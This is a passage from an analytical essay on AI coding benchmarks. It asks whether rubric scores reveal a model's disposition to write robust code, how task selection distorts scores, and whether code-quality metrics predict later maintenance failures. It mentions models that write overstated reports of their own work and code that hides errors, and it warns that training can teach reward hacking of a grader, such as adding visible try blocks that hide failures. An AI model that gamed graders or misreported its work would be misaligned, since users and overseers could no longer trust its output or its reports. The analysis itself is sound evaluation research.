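The estimates are rough because Lu and colleagues report each model at its best reasoning setting, which may differ between sets. Even in June, on a third of the tasks, leading models usually met a demanding maintainer's standards, and an open model was not far behind on those tasks. The headline figure of 13.4% was accurate, but it described the tasks Cognition had picked out as hardest.

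The 13.4% also can't be compared directly with the 45.5% that Opus 5.5 scored in October, because version 2.0 has different tasks and stricter criteria. Version 1.1 offers a better comparison. Epoch AI's chart of version 1.1 uses the hardest 100 tasks. If Cognition's figure for Opus 5.5 refers to the same set, the best score on it rose from 34.3% to 54.6% in less than five months. The comparison is still not exact, because version 1.1 gives a zero to attempts that found the solution online, but if anything that rule should have lowered the later score.

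Scores have also risen on other benchmarks. On 30 refactoring tasks from SWE Atlas, Claude Opus scores rose from under 20% for version 4.1 (August 2025) to 45% for version 4.7 (April 2026), and both test and rubric results improved with each release. On sudo L7, Fable 5.2 scored 20 points higher than Fable 5.1.

A benchmark score can rise without any change in the model. Opus 4.8 had a tasteful solve rate of 25.0% on Senior SWE-Bench on July 7, according to Ehrenberg, and 30.5% on the refreshed board three weeks later. The 5.5-point difference must come from the refresh, the settings or chance, and it is larger than the lead of about four points that Fable 5 had on the earlier board.

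### Which weaknesses have faded

Models have mostly stopped making crude refactoring mistakes, such as deleting a feature they should have moved, and they handle simple moves fairly well. They have become noticeably better at breaking up tangled code, although the best models still failed about half of those tasks in spring 2026. Leftover code and missed files were also still common then. The published breakdown of refactoring faults doesn't cover the autumn models, so it is unknown whether these two problems remain common.

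A model can also do much worse in some languages than its average score suggests. In SWE Atlas, GPT-5.4 passed 51.6% of the Python tasks but only 17.5% of the C and C++ tasks, where Opus 4.7 passed 24.1%. The exact rates are uncertain because only 38 tasks were in those two languages, but a team that works in C++ should not expect the overall score to apply to its work.

Recent models still build things that aren't needed and write overstated reports. The examples above come from Opus 5.5, which is near the top of both sudo L7 and FrontierCode 2.0. A few examples can't show how common these failures are, and neither can the pass rate, since an attempt can fail for any of several reasons. Surge AI has the verdicts on every criterion, tagged by dimension, and could publish how often each model misses the gating criteria on honesty or hidden risks.

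Surge AI built sudo L7 from places where a leading model had failed, which makes its scores especially hard to interpret. To see how much this can matter, suppose that an author has 100 candidate tasks. A model always solves 50 of them, solves 30 half the time and never solves the other 20, so its true pass rate is 65%. The author runs the model once on each task and keeps the ones it fails, which are all 20 impossible tasks and about 15 of the uncertain ones. On those 35 tasks, the model's expected pass rate is

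(15 × 0.5 + 20 × 0) / 35 ≈ 21%

An equally good second model that fails independently of the first would score about 65% on the same 35 tasks. The 44-point gap between the two models would come entirely from how the tasks were selected.

In reality, models share many weaknesses, so the effect is smaller. Surge AI also ran several agents on each task to check that it was difficult for more than one. But the benchmark launched on October 8, a month before Fable 5.2 came out, and Heiner and colleagues don't identify the models whose failures they used. If Fable 5.1 was one of them, part of Fable 5.2's 20-point gain may reflect how the tasks were chosen. The older models' low scores would then overstate how often they failed at ordinary work.

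## Whether some models finish tasks while others build resilient systems

Two models may pass the same share of tests even though only one reliably writes code that copes with failures, and that difference would matter to a company choosing between them. In January 2026, Kottamasu and colleagues reported such a difference in the first version of APEX-SWE, writing that their rubric scores clearly distinguish models that only try to complete the task from models that build resilient systems. Their main example was GPT-5.1 Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for programming. It passed almost as many debugging tasks as Claude Opus 4.5 but did far worse on error handling and organisation.

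The scores are much weaker evidence than they seem that some models finish tasks while others build resilient systems. Later results mostly fit the simpler explanation that better models are better at nearly everything.

### The tasks and the January scores

In each of the 100 Integration tasks, the agent starts with a database, a project tracker called Plane and some of six other services, which include an online shop, a helpdesk and an imitation of Amazon's cloud. The agent might have to fetch all completed issues from Plane, put them in a report and upload it to the imitation cloud. The tests then query the services to check for the expected results.

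Each of the 100 Observability tasks starts from a real bug fix in an open-source project that changed at least 100 lines across at least three files. For each task, engineers wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of ordinary log messages and mixed in 10 to 20 lines that show symptoms of the bug. The agent gets a summary of the user's complaint but no failing test, so it has to find the cause from the logs, the developers' chats and the code. The result depends on hidden tests, scored by the SWE-bench rule.

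Kottamasu and colleagues ran eight models in January and eleven in March. They kept the rubric out of the leaderboard both times, so the claim about resilience rests on separate scores. These are the January results for Observability:

| Model | Tasks passed | Individual tests passed | Functional | Robustness | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15% | 27.4% | 59.2% | 56.0% | 59.9% |
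| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 32.1% | 53.5% | 57.3% | 60.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14% | 29.6% | 47.4% | 50.7% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 12% | 22.3% | 32.9% | 31.3% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 11% | 15.1% | 52.8% | 50.9% | 55.7% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 9% | 11.4% | 42.6% | 47.5% | 49.2% |
| Grok 4 | 6% | 8.7% | 40.9% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3% | 6.4% | 19.9% | 23.9% | 29.6% |

On Integration tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest robustness score, 52.2%, just ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 51.8%. Grok 4 and Qwen3 Coder scored between 29% and 33%. In one task, both wrote important infrastructure code without error handling.

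### GPT-5.1 Codex and the happy path

According to Kottamasu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 Codex often sacrifices modularity and graceful error handling for happy-path solutions that satisfy the tests. Its pass rate is close to that of Opus (12% versus 14%), but its robustness score is much lower (31.3% versus 57.3%).

A model that codes only for the happy path should have a decent functional score and a poor robustness score. But GPT-5.1 Codex has the second-lowest functional score of the eight models, and its robustness score is only 1.6 points below that. Gemini 3 Pro, which the paper praises for defensive coding, has a larger drop of 3.2 points. By this measure, GPT-5.1 Codex isn't unusually careless about errors, since the grader gave it low marks for everything.

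Correlations show the same thing for the whole group. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relation. The January table gives these values:

| Scores compared | All eight models | Without GPT-5.1 Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Functional and robustness | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Robustness and style | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Tasks passed and functional | 0.79 | 0.90 |
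| Tasks passed and robustness | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Anyone who knows a model's functional score can predict its robustness score to within a few points, so the robustness category adds very little to what the functional one already shows about a model. The tests and the rubric disagree more, but mostly because of one model. Without GPT-5.1 Codex, the models that pass more tasks are also, with few exceptions, the ones with more robust code. (Eight models are a small sample, too. The true value behind the 0.75 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.95.)

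A patch can easily do what the user asked and still hide every error, so functional and robust code are different even though the two scores correlate strongly across models. Because of that correlation, these eight averages can't show which models tend to write such patches.

The style scores partly support the claim. Seven of the models have their highest rubric score in style, while GPT-5.1 Codex has its lowest there. Its code may have been less well organised than its other scores suggest, but this is too little evidence for a general theory of how the model approaches coding.

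The Integration scores separate the categories somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.79 between functional and robustness scores. But tasks passed and robustness have a correlation of 0.85, so models that finished more Integration tasks also tended to write more robust code.

A tendency to write fragile code should also appear in both kinds of task, but Qwen3 Coder, one of the two fragile examples on Integration, has the third-highest robustness score on Observability. Opus 4.5 was the most robust model on Observability but wasn't among the top three on Integration, where Kimi K2 came third with a little over 40%.

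### Other reasons for a low score

The largest problem is that the claim is about solutions that pass the tests, but the robustness averages mostly describe attempts that failed them. GPT-5.1 Codex passed 12% of its Observability tasks and Opus passed 14%, so at least 86% of the attempts behind each score didn't pass.

If every task counts equally, passing patches can explain at most 14 of the 26 points between Opus and GPT-5.1 Codex. That limit assumes that every passing patch by Opus met all of its robustness criteria, which would add 14 points to its average, and that the passing patches by GPT-5.1 Codex met none, which would add nothing. At least 12 points must therefore come from patches that failed the tests. Comparing only the passing patches would test the claim much better, and Kottamasu and colleagues could do this with their existing grades.

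They also graded runs that hit the one-hour limit. Suppose a model finishes half its tasks, and its finished patches meet 62% of the criteria in every category. If it submits nothing useful for the other half, it averages 31% in every category, which is almost exactly the pattern of GPT-5.1 Codex. The low scores would then come from the model being slow or getting stuck, not from it writing fragile code. The scores can't show whether this happened with GPT-5.1 Codex.

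Gemini 3 Pro was both the grader and one of the models graded. It has the highest functional score, 5.7 points above Opus, although Opus passed more of the individual tests. Mild self-preference could explain this, but so could fair grading if Gemini's partial solutions were better. Neither explains why Gemini would grade GPT-5.1 Codex in particular harshly.

The January results don't include margins of error. If two models each attempt 100 tasks, the margin of error for a gap between 12% and 14% is about nine points, which is too wide to tell which model passes more. The 26-point gap in robustness is too large to be due to chance. Something about GPT-5.1 Codex's patches consistently earned low grades, but the averages don't show what.

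How the models ranked also depended on which tasks were used. DeepSeek V3 came sixth of eight on the full benchmark with 13.5%, but tied for second on the 50 public practice tasks with 30%.

### The fragile model changes

The March version identifies Grok 4, instead of GPT-5.1 Codex, as the fragile model. Grok 4 passed 36.3% of the Integration tasks but met only 46.4% of the robustness criteria.

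Six models appear in both versions. The January scores for Integration in this table come from simple arithmetic, since a model's overall score is the average of its two halves:

| Model | Integration, January | Integration, March | Observability, January | Observability, March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 50.7% | 14% | 26.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 43.3% | 14% | 18.7% |
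| GPT-5.1 Codex | 30% | 37.7% | 12% | 20.3% |
| Grok 4 | 14% | 36.3% | 6% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 34.0% | 15% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 22% | 18.3% | 9% | 4.0% |

Grok 4 gained 22 points on Integration, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from first place to ninth. The models are nominally the same, so the tasks, the harness or the scoring must have changed a lot between the versions, and the March results are more a new measurement than a repeat of the old one.

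The robustness scores changed even more. Kimi K2's score on Integration rose from a little over 40% to 72.1%, while its pass rate fell slightly. It also worked faster than any other model, taking 19 steps per task compared with an average of 54, and Kottamasu and colleagues say it often started acting before it had enough context. Its 72.1%, compared with 46.4% for Grok 4, implies that the hastiest of the eleven models was much more careful about errors than Grok 4, which would be strange.

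Grok 4 passes twice as many tasks as Kimi K2 but has a much lower robustness score, a pattern that the January table lacked. But the problem with failed attempts is worse here, because Kimi K2 failed more than 80% of the tasks. The grader reads code, and a `try` block is easy to see even in a script that doesn't work.

The paper's detailed cases show more about why agents failed than the rubric averages do. In one Integration task, GPT-5.1 Codex had to report completed issues from Plane. It skipped the ready-made connection to Plane, wrote its own requests and spent over 60% of its 83 steps on refused logins. Its final script reported "0 completed issues" because it couldn't log in. This is the same fault as in a contact script that reports success even though every upload failed.

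But all six tests failed as well, so this isn't an example of code that passes its tests and breaks later. GPT-5.2 Codex had a similar failure. It wrote a stock alert that listed three products when six were running low, and never compared its output with the data. Across all the models, Kottamasu and colleagues attribute 52% of Integration failures to too little checking. They call the opposite habit "epistemic discipline", which means separating what the agent has assumed from what it has verified. Successful agents had it on both kinds of task, which suggests that whatever makes agents careful also helps them finish.

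### The leaderboard since March

When Hiremath, Kottamasu and colleagues (2026) announced the benchmark in March, GPT-5.3 Codex was in first place with 41.5%, although the March paper has no results for it. By late November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Opus 5.5 first at 67.6% and Sonnet 5.5 second at 66.4%, with margins of about six points, followed by three more Claude models.

The public pages show only pass rates, so they don't update the claim about resilience. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for SWEs* mentions the rubric for functional requirements, robustness and style, but gives no scores for each category. It also says that a model grader applies rubrics to the agents' work, but doesn't mention that the papers rank models by tests. The scoring may have changed, or the text may be a general description of Mercor's benchmarks.

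Another reason to treat the scores with some caution is that one fell without explanation. Mercor's *Best AI models for coding & software engineering work* listed Claude Fable 5 at 65.5% in July, but the November page lists it at 58.9%. The drop is about as large as the margin of error.

The fragility of the model cited as an example in March did not hurt its successors' pass rates. According to Mercor's *Model releases*, one of those successors, Grok 4.5, took the overall lead on Integration when it came out.

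### Close scores that spread apart

FrontierCode gives better evidence on this question, because an attempt there scores zero unless it meets the maintainer's blocking criteria. Eight models have scores on both version 1.1 and the stricter version 2.0:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
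| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The best and worst models are less than 11 points apart on version 1.1 and almost 28 points apart on version 2.0. The stricter criteria in version 2.0 may have revealed that six models had only been finishing tasks, but the wider range alone doesn't establish this.

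But apart from SWE-2, which drops from third to sixth, the order barely changes. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.94, and a one-point difference on version 1.1 corresponds to about 2.5 points on version 2.0, so the new version mostly stretches the old differences. If it measured a separate trait, some models with low scores on version 1.1 should have done well on version 2.0, but none did. Cognition itself describes the result as a clearer separation between tiers of capability.

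Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further training, and the two models' scores fall by almost the same amount in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). SWE-2's fall is therefore probably not the result of training too closely on the company's older benchmark. SWE-2 leads Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, so the extra training helped just as much under the stricter criteria. This is a bit surprising, because the training reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a penalty for cost, and such a penalty might teach a model to cut corners.

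The same models also spread apart on tests. Terminal-Bench is a set of tasks that agents carry out on a command line. A program checks the result, so code style doesn't count. Version 4 is much harder than version 2.1:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 92.8% | 27.3% |
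| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 88.3% | 21.5% |

SWE-2 beats GPT-6 Astra on the easier version of Terminal-Bench but gets less than half of Astra's score on the harder one. The gap on the harder version is wider than on FrontierCode 2.0, though Terminal-Bench uses no rubric. Most good models solve easy tasks, so differences in ability show up more on harder ones. FrontierCode 2.0 has larger tasks as well as stricter criteria, so its scores would probably have spread out even if the criteria had stayed the same.

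Hard benchmarks disagree on how far apart Kimi K3 and Opus 5.5 are. On DeepSWE v1.1, a set of 113 original tasks that each need a large new fix, Kimi K3 scores 72.9% and Opus 5.5 scores 72.3%, according to Mercor's page. On FrontierCode 2.0, Opus leads by almost 28 points. Cognition argues that most coding benchmarks spell out their requirements, whereas FrontierCode tests whether an agent can infer unstated ones. Kimi K3 may be much better at following a full specification than at completing a vague one. That would be a weakness in production, but working out what a user needs is an ability, and it seems wrong to say that a model that lacks it doesn't care about quality.

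### Disposition or ability

The claim that some models finish tasks while others build resilient systems is about disposition, meaning what a model tends to do when it has several options. Disposition differs from general ability, which is how hard a task the model can do. If two models are equally capable, only a difference in disposition would justify choosing one because it writes sturdier code.

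To separate them, one has to compare models with similar ability. The four models below have similar scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in Mercor's runs. With 66 tasks, the margin of error is about 12 points, so none of them is clearly ahead. Their scores on sudo L7, which also judges honesty, care and communication, are far apart:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | sudo L7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59.6% | 33.9% |
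| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.0% | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 51.5% | 50.6% |

Sonnet 5.5 has the lowest score on Terminal-Bench and the highest on sudo L7. Its 18.4-point lead over Fable 5.1 on sudo L7 is larger than even the conservative margin of error. This is decent evidence that the two models behave differently in ways raw ability doesn't explain, although Surge AI built sudo L7 from one or more models' failures, which may have lowered some scores unfairly. Both models come from Anthropic, so the difference isn't due to one company's models being more careful than another's.

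GPT-5.5 is an even clearer example on Senior SWE-Bench. In early July it led four models on basic solves but came last on tasteful ones. By the end of the month, OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol was tied for first on tasteful solves. If GPT-5.5 tended to write working but clumsy code, OpenAI seems to have largely fixed that within one generation.

METR's maintainers saw a similar weakness in GPT-5. So there is some support for a milder version of the claim, that models with similar test scores can differ in how acceptable their code is, at least for a while. But the evidence concerns taste, maintainability and honest reporting. None of it compares how two equally capable models' code behaves when a service goes down, which is what "resilient" ought to mean.

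One model can also score higher than another on one measure of quality and lower on a second, so a single scale from "finishes tasks" to "builds good systems" can't capture these differences. Shi and colleagues scored finished software on code quality and on how well it serves the user. With the OpenHands harness, GLM-5.2 scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on code quality but 7.5 points lower on user experience. In Claude Code, LongCat-2.0 and GLM-5.3 had almost identical code-quality scores, 90.85 and 90.70, but GLM-5.3 scored 5.7 points higher on user experience.

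### Asking for better code

The trials described earlier suggest that adding a sentence to the request asking for robust code doesn't fix most of the problem, as it should if a model can write such code but doesn't by default. General instructions about quality didn't help in Kadam's experiments, naming the security weakness to avoid helped only slightly, and agents mostly didn't follow requests for logging.

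None of these experiments ran the APEX-SWE tasks both with and without a request for error handling, which would be the most direct test of Kottamasu and colleagues' claim. Half of that comparison already exists, so completing it would take little extra work.

Specific feedback works much better than a retry alone. When Shi and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro repair instructions for a second attempt, just under a third of its gain came from trying again, and the rest came from being told what was wrong. In one case, the model was told that an interface was missing and added the pages, forms and navigation.

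That result is partly about functional gaps, and the same grader scored both attempts, but it fits the other results well. An agent told to "handle errors properly" has to work out which errors matter. An agent told that "the script reports 500 copied contacts even when the service refuses two" only has to make the repair, which a capable model can usually manage. The agents' main difficulty seems to be noticing the fault, which is closer to a lack of ability than to a lack of concern.

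A review followed by a list of specific faults is therefore likely to help a team that uses agents more than a paragraph about high standards at the top of the request. But a person or another model has to find the faults first.

### Rewarding better code

Training could teach a model to look for those faults without a reviewer. Take the earlier example of eight contact scripts, where training on tests favoured all five passing versions equally, although only two of them were careful. Suppose that the reward is instead the share of ten rubric criteria that a version meets:

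| Versions | Criteria met | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two careful ones that pass | 9 of 10 | 0.9 | +0.375 |
| Three plain ones that pass | 5 of 10 | 0.5 | −0.025 |
| Three that fail | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | −0.225 |

The average reward is (2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.3) / 8 = 0.525. Training now makes the two careful versions more likely and the plain ones slightly less likely. The model also still learns when all eight versions pass, as long as they differ in quality.

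Surge AI has tried rewards like this outside programming. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, compute

reward = share of required criteria met + α × share of bonus criteria met − β × share of prohibitions broken

where α and β set how much the extras and the violations count. They trained a small model on about 900 tasks such as business writing and scheduling, with 10 to 40 criteria each and both α and β at zero. On similar tasks that it hadn't seen, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. That result comes from a single training run.

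They also trained a larger model, GLM 4.6, in a simulated company where it handled customer support. It solved 25.4% of held-out tasks before the training and 36.8% after it. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many different tools, the share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 9.3% to 17.6%. This is encouraging, because a model must also meet many requirements at once, every time, to satisfy a production rubric. But neither experiment measured code quality.

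Rubrics are also used to train coding agents, though mostly to improve how the agents work. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent propose several next steps at each point in a task. A model grader with access to the human fix picked the best step using four criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning ahead, and avoiding errors. The last criterion covers the agent's own mistakes, such as opening a file that doesn't exist, not error handling in the finished program. The team kept only the attempts that passed the tests and trained a model on 500 of them.

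The trained model solved 42.6% of SWE-bench Verified. A copy trained on attempts chosen by tests alone solved 36.6%, and the untrained model solved 28.0%. The trained model also made fewer slips and needed fewer steps, 32 instead of 35. These gains are useful, but nobody checked whether the better model's patches were any less fragile than the other's.

The rubric in *SWE-TRACE* (2026) rewards an agent for finding the right files, making the right kind of edit, not repeating useless checks and staying within a step budget. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) uses rubrics to predict how well an unfinished attempt will turn out. Its suggested criteria include a correct diagnosis and protection against breaking existing behaviour, but not readable or modular code.

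Adding rubric rewards to good tests doesn't always help a model pass more tests. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a small model on 12,000 programming problems. Rewarding whole answers by rubric did not beat training without rubrics on two of four benchmarks. Applying the rubric's verdicts to individual steps worked better on all four, by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

Raghavendra and colleagues' agent-written rubrics look like a natural source of such rewards, but they used them only to choose between finished patches. *Agentic Rubrics* leaves training models with these rubrics to future work and names reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without doing the work, as one difficulty. The team also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, to write rubrics by imitating 2,000 examples from Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then chose working patches much better than before, so a shortage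 of rubrics is unlikely to be the obstacle to such training.

The grader is a more serious problem. Mehta and colleagues warn that models learn to exploit a grader's mistakes very efficiently during training, and graders have so far been weakest on robustness. A model that earns points for every visible `try` block will learn to write `try` blocks, including ones that hide refused contacts. Training against such a grader could easily raise the robustness score while making the code worse.

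Surge AI guards against this by editing a good answer so that it should fail a criterion, then checking that the grader's verdict changes. For the contact script, a developer would take a version that reports every refused contact, edit it to ignore the service's replies, and use the grader for rewards only once it fails the edited version. It would then be fairly easy to test whether rubric rewards make agents' code more resilient. The developer could train one copy of a model with tests and another with tests and robustness criteria, then run both copies' programs against services set up to fail.

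## Whether low quality scores predict later trouble

A quality criterion is worth training for only if missing it causes trouble later. A duplicated loop in the contact script does no harm until someone has to change it. The direct test would be to grade many patches with a rubric, keep building on them and see which grades predicted failures. None of the studies below did exactly this. Some had agents extend earlier code and counted how often the agents failed, and others followed real projects for months.

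The results suggest that later trouble depends much more on whether the earlier code works than on how it looks. But there is too little evidence to rule out an effect of code structure.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems divided into 196 stages, called checkpoints. The agent sees the requirements one checkpoint at a time. It starts each checkpoint with its own earlier code but no memory of writing it, and never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. If the agent ties the first version closely to Python, it has to rework that version later.

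The benchmark measures two kinds of decay. Structural erosion is the concentration of a program's logic in a few overgrown functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly the number of decision points in a function plus one:

mass of a function = CC × √(lines of code)

erosion = (mass of functions with CC above 10) / (mass of all functions)

verbosity = (lines that are duplicated or match a wasteful pattern) / (all lines)

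Suppose the contact script has grown to three functions, with complexities of 12, 4 and 3 and lengths of 64, 25 and 16 lines. Their masses are 12 × 8 = 96, 4 × 5 = 20 and 3 × 4 = 12, so erosion is 96/128 = 75%. If a developer splits the largest function into two with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion falls to zero, even though the program still makes the same decisions. The cutoff makes the measure rather unstable for small programs.

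Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints, partly because it handled seven options with seven near-identical pairs of branches. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 for 473 open-source Python projects. The verbosity gap may be inflated, because the team designed its checks for 137 wasteful patterns to catch agents' habits.

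No model solved any problem completely. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints. Between the first and last checkpoints, the pass rate fell from 80.1% to 62.2% on tests of error behaviour and from 62.7% to 57.7% on the hidden tests of ordinary functions. Robustness seems to decline more than ordinary function as a program grows, unless the later error tests were harder.

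Newer models do better but still often fail. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* describes a small test in September 2026 in which Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol each passed 10 of 30 checkpoints.

Orlanski and colleagues don't test whether erosion leads to failure. Across the 15 models in their tables, erosion and the share of checkpoints solved have a correlation of about −0.5, so models with less eroded code tended to solve more. That correlation comes entirely from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and among the other 13 models it is about 0.1.

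A better clue comes from their experiment with prompts. One prompt listed specific wasteful habits and told the agent to avoid them:

| Model | Erosion, plain prompt → quality prompt | Verbosity | Checkpoints solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% |

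The prompt clearly made the code tidier, unlike the general instructions in Kadam's experiments. The code started out better but usually still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. Asking for a written plan first had a similar but smaller effect, and the two prompts raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average.

Halving erosion didn't help agents solve more checkpoints, as it should have if erosion caused many of the failures. This is only modest evidence against erosion as a cause, since the prompt could have distracted the agents from correctness. GPT-5.5 also solved only 11 fewer checkpoints, and the plain-prompt figures come from each model's best run, which makes any fall look larger.

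### The same task on human code and on agent code

SlopCodeBench can't show whether agents would have done better with human code, because no human wrote a version of the same programs. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison with a framework called CodeThread. The framework takes a task from a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, deletes the contents of the functions the task concerns, and has an agent write them again. It keeps the agent's version only if that version passes the tests that the original code passed and doesn't already solve the benchmark task. The agent then attempts the task twice, once on the human code and once on the agent-written code.

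Agents solved fewer tasks on agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gap was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro. Averaged over the four models, the gap was 4 points for bug fixes and 8 points for refactoring. (The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which are now more than a year old.)

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, ran a similar comparison over longer sequences. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts each later task once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. Five coding systems, each with two models, gave 1,996 pairs of attempts. A negative gap means that agents did worse on their own code:

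| The agent's own starting code | Pairs | Gap in new tasks solved | Gap if earlier tests must also pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | −5.6 points | −14.0 points |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | +2.3 points |

About 5.1 of the 5.6 points in the first row come from cases where the agent's code had already failed earlier tests (7.6 × 1,349/1,996). The gaps in the remaining cases are too small to distinguish from chance.

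One of those failures happened in python-unidiff, a library that reads lists of code changes. The agent had to add a function that accepts such a list as text. Its version dropped the line endings when it split the text, so it failed the hidden tests. The next task was to make another part of the library accept text. The agent reused its faulty splitting and failed again. When it started that task from the developers' code instead, it reused their correct method and passed.

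Two claims drawn from these papers both need qualifying: that maintainability metrics don't explain the gap, and that behaviour that was already broken does.

Neither paper found that the complexity or length of the inherited code predicted failure, but neither could have detected a moderate effect. Patel and colleagues analysed 405 cases in which an agent succeeded on only one of the two versions. Their results are consistent with cyclomatic complexity roughly halving the odds that the agent succeeds only on the human version, raising them by 60%, or anything in between. Pan and colleagues had just 36 cases in which an agent failed on its own test-passing code but succeeded on the developers'. Their results don't rule out that an earlier change one standard deviation larger multiplies the odds of such a failure by 2.7.

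The term "already broken" is also misleading, since much of this behaviour never worked. At the second task in a sequence, an inherited failure means the agent's first attempt didn't pass the first task's tests. In 28% of the inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change. Most later tasks extend or depend on earlier ones, so it isn't surprising that unfinished work made them harder.

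The papers' results also conflict less than they seem to. CodeThread finds a gap even though the inherited code passes the existing tests, while Pan and colleagues say their data rule out a disadvantage of more than half a point for code that passes its tests. But that limit applies to the stricter measure, which also counts earlier tests. For new tasks alone, the disadvantage could be as large as about 4 points, close to CodeThread's average for bug fixes. The tasks differ as well. A typical change in SWE-Maintain covers 17 lines in one file, while the SWE-Bench Pro tasks in CodeThread change five files on average, and structure probably matters more when an agent has to edit many places.

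Agent code that passes its tests can still behave differently from the human version. Patel and colleagues had a model look for changes in how the agent's version checked inputs or handled errors, such as returning an empty value where the human code raised an error. Among the 405 cases, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high when there was such a change. The model traced about a fifth of the failures it examined to these changes. Some of those failures may be unfair to the agent, because the later tests were written for the human code and could reject a reasonable alternative. Even so, this is the closest these experiments come to linking error handling with later failures.

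This evidence supports giving the most weight in a rubric to functional criteria and to regression criteria, which require that earlier behaviour still works. Robustness criteria have some support, particularly those about behaviour that no test covers. Style criteria have the least support, so the low weights they usually get look sensible.

A rubric can still catch things that tests miss for a long time. In a SWE-Maintain project called parse_crontab, an agent had to make a program work under Python 3. The developer defined a replacement for a missing function once for the whole file, but the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Its patch passed the tests for that task and the next. By the third task, the file contained new code that relied on the developer's definition, and eight of ten tests failed. A criterion such as "The whole file works under Python 3" might have prompted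 a more general fix. (The case is a little harsh on the agent, since people working from the developer's version wrote the new code.)

Pan and colleagues advise teams to keep earlier tests passing after every agent change and not to review agents' code for style or structural drift. The advice about tests is well supported, but the advice about structure goes further than the evidence supports, because the experiment covered only three small consecutive changes in projects with a median length of about 1,700 lines.

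### What happens in real projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, and 1,380 similar projects that didn't, then compared the changes in the two groups. For example, if code warnings rose from 100 to 143 among adopters and from 100 to 110 among the others, the estimated effect would be 143/110, or 30% more warnings.

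Cursor adopters had an estimated 30% more warnings and 42% more complexity in their code, and both increases lasted. They also wrote much more code, but only for about two months. Larger programs naturally have more warnings and complexity. When the researchers accounted for size and pace of work, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings and added about 9% to complexity.

He et al. also tested whether complexity slows a project down later, and their result is the best evidence that a structural measure predicts a practical problem. Their model's coefficient is −0.718 on logarithmic scales, so a project whose complexity doubles would add about 39% fewer lines in the following month (1 − 2^−0.718). They report 64.5%, which doesn't match the coefficient. Lines added are also a crude measure of progress, since a month spent simplifying code may add very few.

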